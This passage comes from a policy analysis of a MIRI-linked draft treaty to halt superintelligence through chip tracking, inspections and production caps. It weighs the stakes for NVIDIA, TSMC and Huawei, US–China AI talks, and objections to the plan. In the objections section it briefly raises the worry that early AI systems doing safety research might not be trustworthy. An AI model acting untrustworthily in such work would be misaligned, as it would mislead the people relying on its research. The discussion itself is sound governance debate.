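The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers states access in exchange for inspections, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable when the technology is superintelligence. If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, their draft would allow members to take further steps to disrupt a project. States with no vote on the council would have good reason to ask who decides when such action is justified.

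### What NVIDIA, TSMC and Huawei stand to gain or lose

In November 2026, NVIDIA told investors that its outlook assumed no revenue from data-centre chip sales in China, and still forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. A treaty that allowed tracked sales to China would therefore bring NVIDIA new business. A production cap would probably cost it far more than those sales would bring in, since it expects revenue to grow by 75% in the financial year ending in January 2028.

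NVIDIA is also tightening its controls. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the board reinstated him later that month. The company has set up a board committee on national security and export control and is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes should improve the records that an inspectorate would need, although the company has not offered them for that purpose.

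TSMC has been checking its customers' data-centre sites to see whether demand for AI chips is real. A cap would reduce that demand below the level TSMC is building for. Official inspections might help the company by protecting it from another case like Sophgo's.

Huawei, which does not publish its AI chip shipments, probably has the least to gain. American export controls protect it from NVIDIA, its strongest competitor, in much of the Chinese market. The draft would let NVIDIA sell to China with a presumption of approval, while inspectors would examine Huawei's memory supply and any fabs it controls. Beijing would probably have to order Huawei to cooperate.

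All chip owners would lose some control over their property, but the draft leaves large data centres in private hands. Governments would struggle to buy out the owners because, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $620 billion. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could compel this through its power to take private property for public use, which would require it to pay compensation.

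### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, although he says that people have to watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would give up the American lead. The draft would also presume approval for chip sales between members, which would undo much of current US policy on chip exports to China.

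Some American politicians disagree with Trump. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Xi's public position sounds more favourable to a treaty. In Shenzhen, he said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Endorsing that is much easier than opening SMIC to American inspectors. The draft would give Beijing legal access to American chips and an equal vote with Washington, and it would stop the United States from getting further ahead. In return, China would have to reveal its production figures and give up its chance of taking the lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which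 makes cooperation harder.

### Whether chip controls undermine a later treaty

Chip tracking depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and export controls might reduce that concentration. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that restricting the company's access to China would strengthen its competitors there, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil. If he is right, whenever a Chinese buyer switches from NVIDIA to Huawei, some chip production moves out of factories that Washington can influence and into factories that inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission.

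A US rule announced on 16 November may add to this pressure. It restricts Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad, so some of the demand will probably move to Huawei.

In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200, even though Washington allows some sales, because it is trying to develop its own chips. He thinks it is probably many years behind. The few orders suggest that selling China more American chips would not end its drive for independence. That drive began well before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, as China set up its first large national chip fund in 2014.

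Limiting chip sales to China raises demand for Chinese chips, while limiting sales of lithography machines makes those chips harder to produce. SMIC still has no extreme ultraviolet machines, and Chinese designers have supplied only a small part of the world's computing capacity. The best way to keep production concentrated may therefore be to sell China tracked chips while restricting equipment, which is roughly what the MIRI draft does for its members.

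Allowing more American chips into China before a treaty would carry a risk, because the Chinese government would have more chips it could hide and no inspectors would be there to find them.

### How far the US–China dialogue has gone

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing may share little for the same reason. The first discussion took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

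Later that month, during Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The two are almost identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence", and neither quoted passage mentions chips or verification.

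On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. After the summit, he said the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA, and TechRadar reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

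Chips were a source of friction between the United States and China in November. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new US rule on remote access, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw US chip restrictions as a threat to improved relations. By early December, neither government had announced a plan to exchange chip inventories or admit inspectors, and it was unclear whether they had held the separate round of AI talks due in November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

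The incident channel could still help prepare for a treaty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Exchanging chip inventories would take similar preparation. McGuire, however, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

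### Objections to a halt and to its inspectors

Many opponents reject the halt itself. Trump fears that rules would destroy the technology's potential. Others would rather build defences against dangerous AI, or pause briefly and use AI systems to do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-enabled weapons may be much easier to use than to defend against. They also doubt that the first systems able to do this research would be trustworthy or finish it quickly. Someone who opposes the halt could still support a chip register, since it would be just as useful for enforcing a shorter pause or a higher limit on training.

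An authoritarian government could also abuse the treaty's centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that continuing without a treaty is more dangerous, because control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting.

This reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. To someone who doubts that, the treaty would bring extensive surveillance for little benefit. The safeguards would also offer little protection to a researcher in a country without independent courts. Counting chips is less intrusive than monitoring people, so a treaty without the research restrictions would avoid much of this objection. However, better algorithms would then make its limits less effective sooner.

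States could also use inspections as cover for spying. In 1999, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The MIRI draft might make states more suspicious of spying, because some of the inspectors in each data centre would openly represent the rival government.
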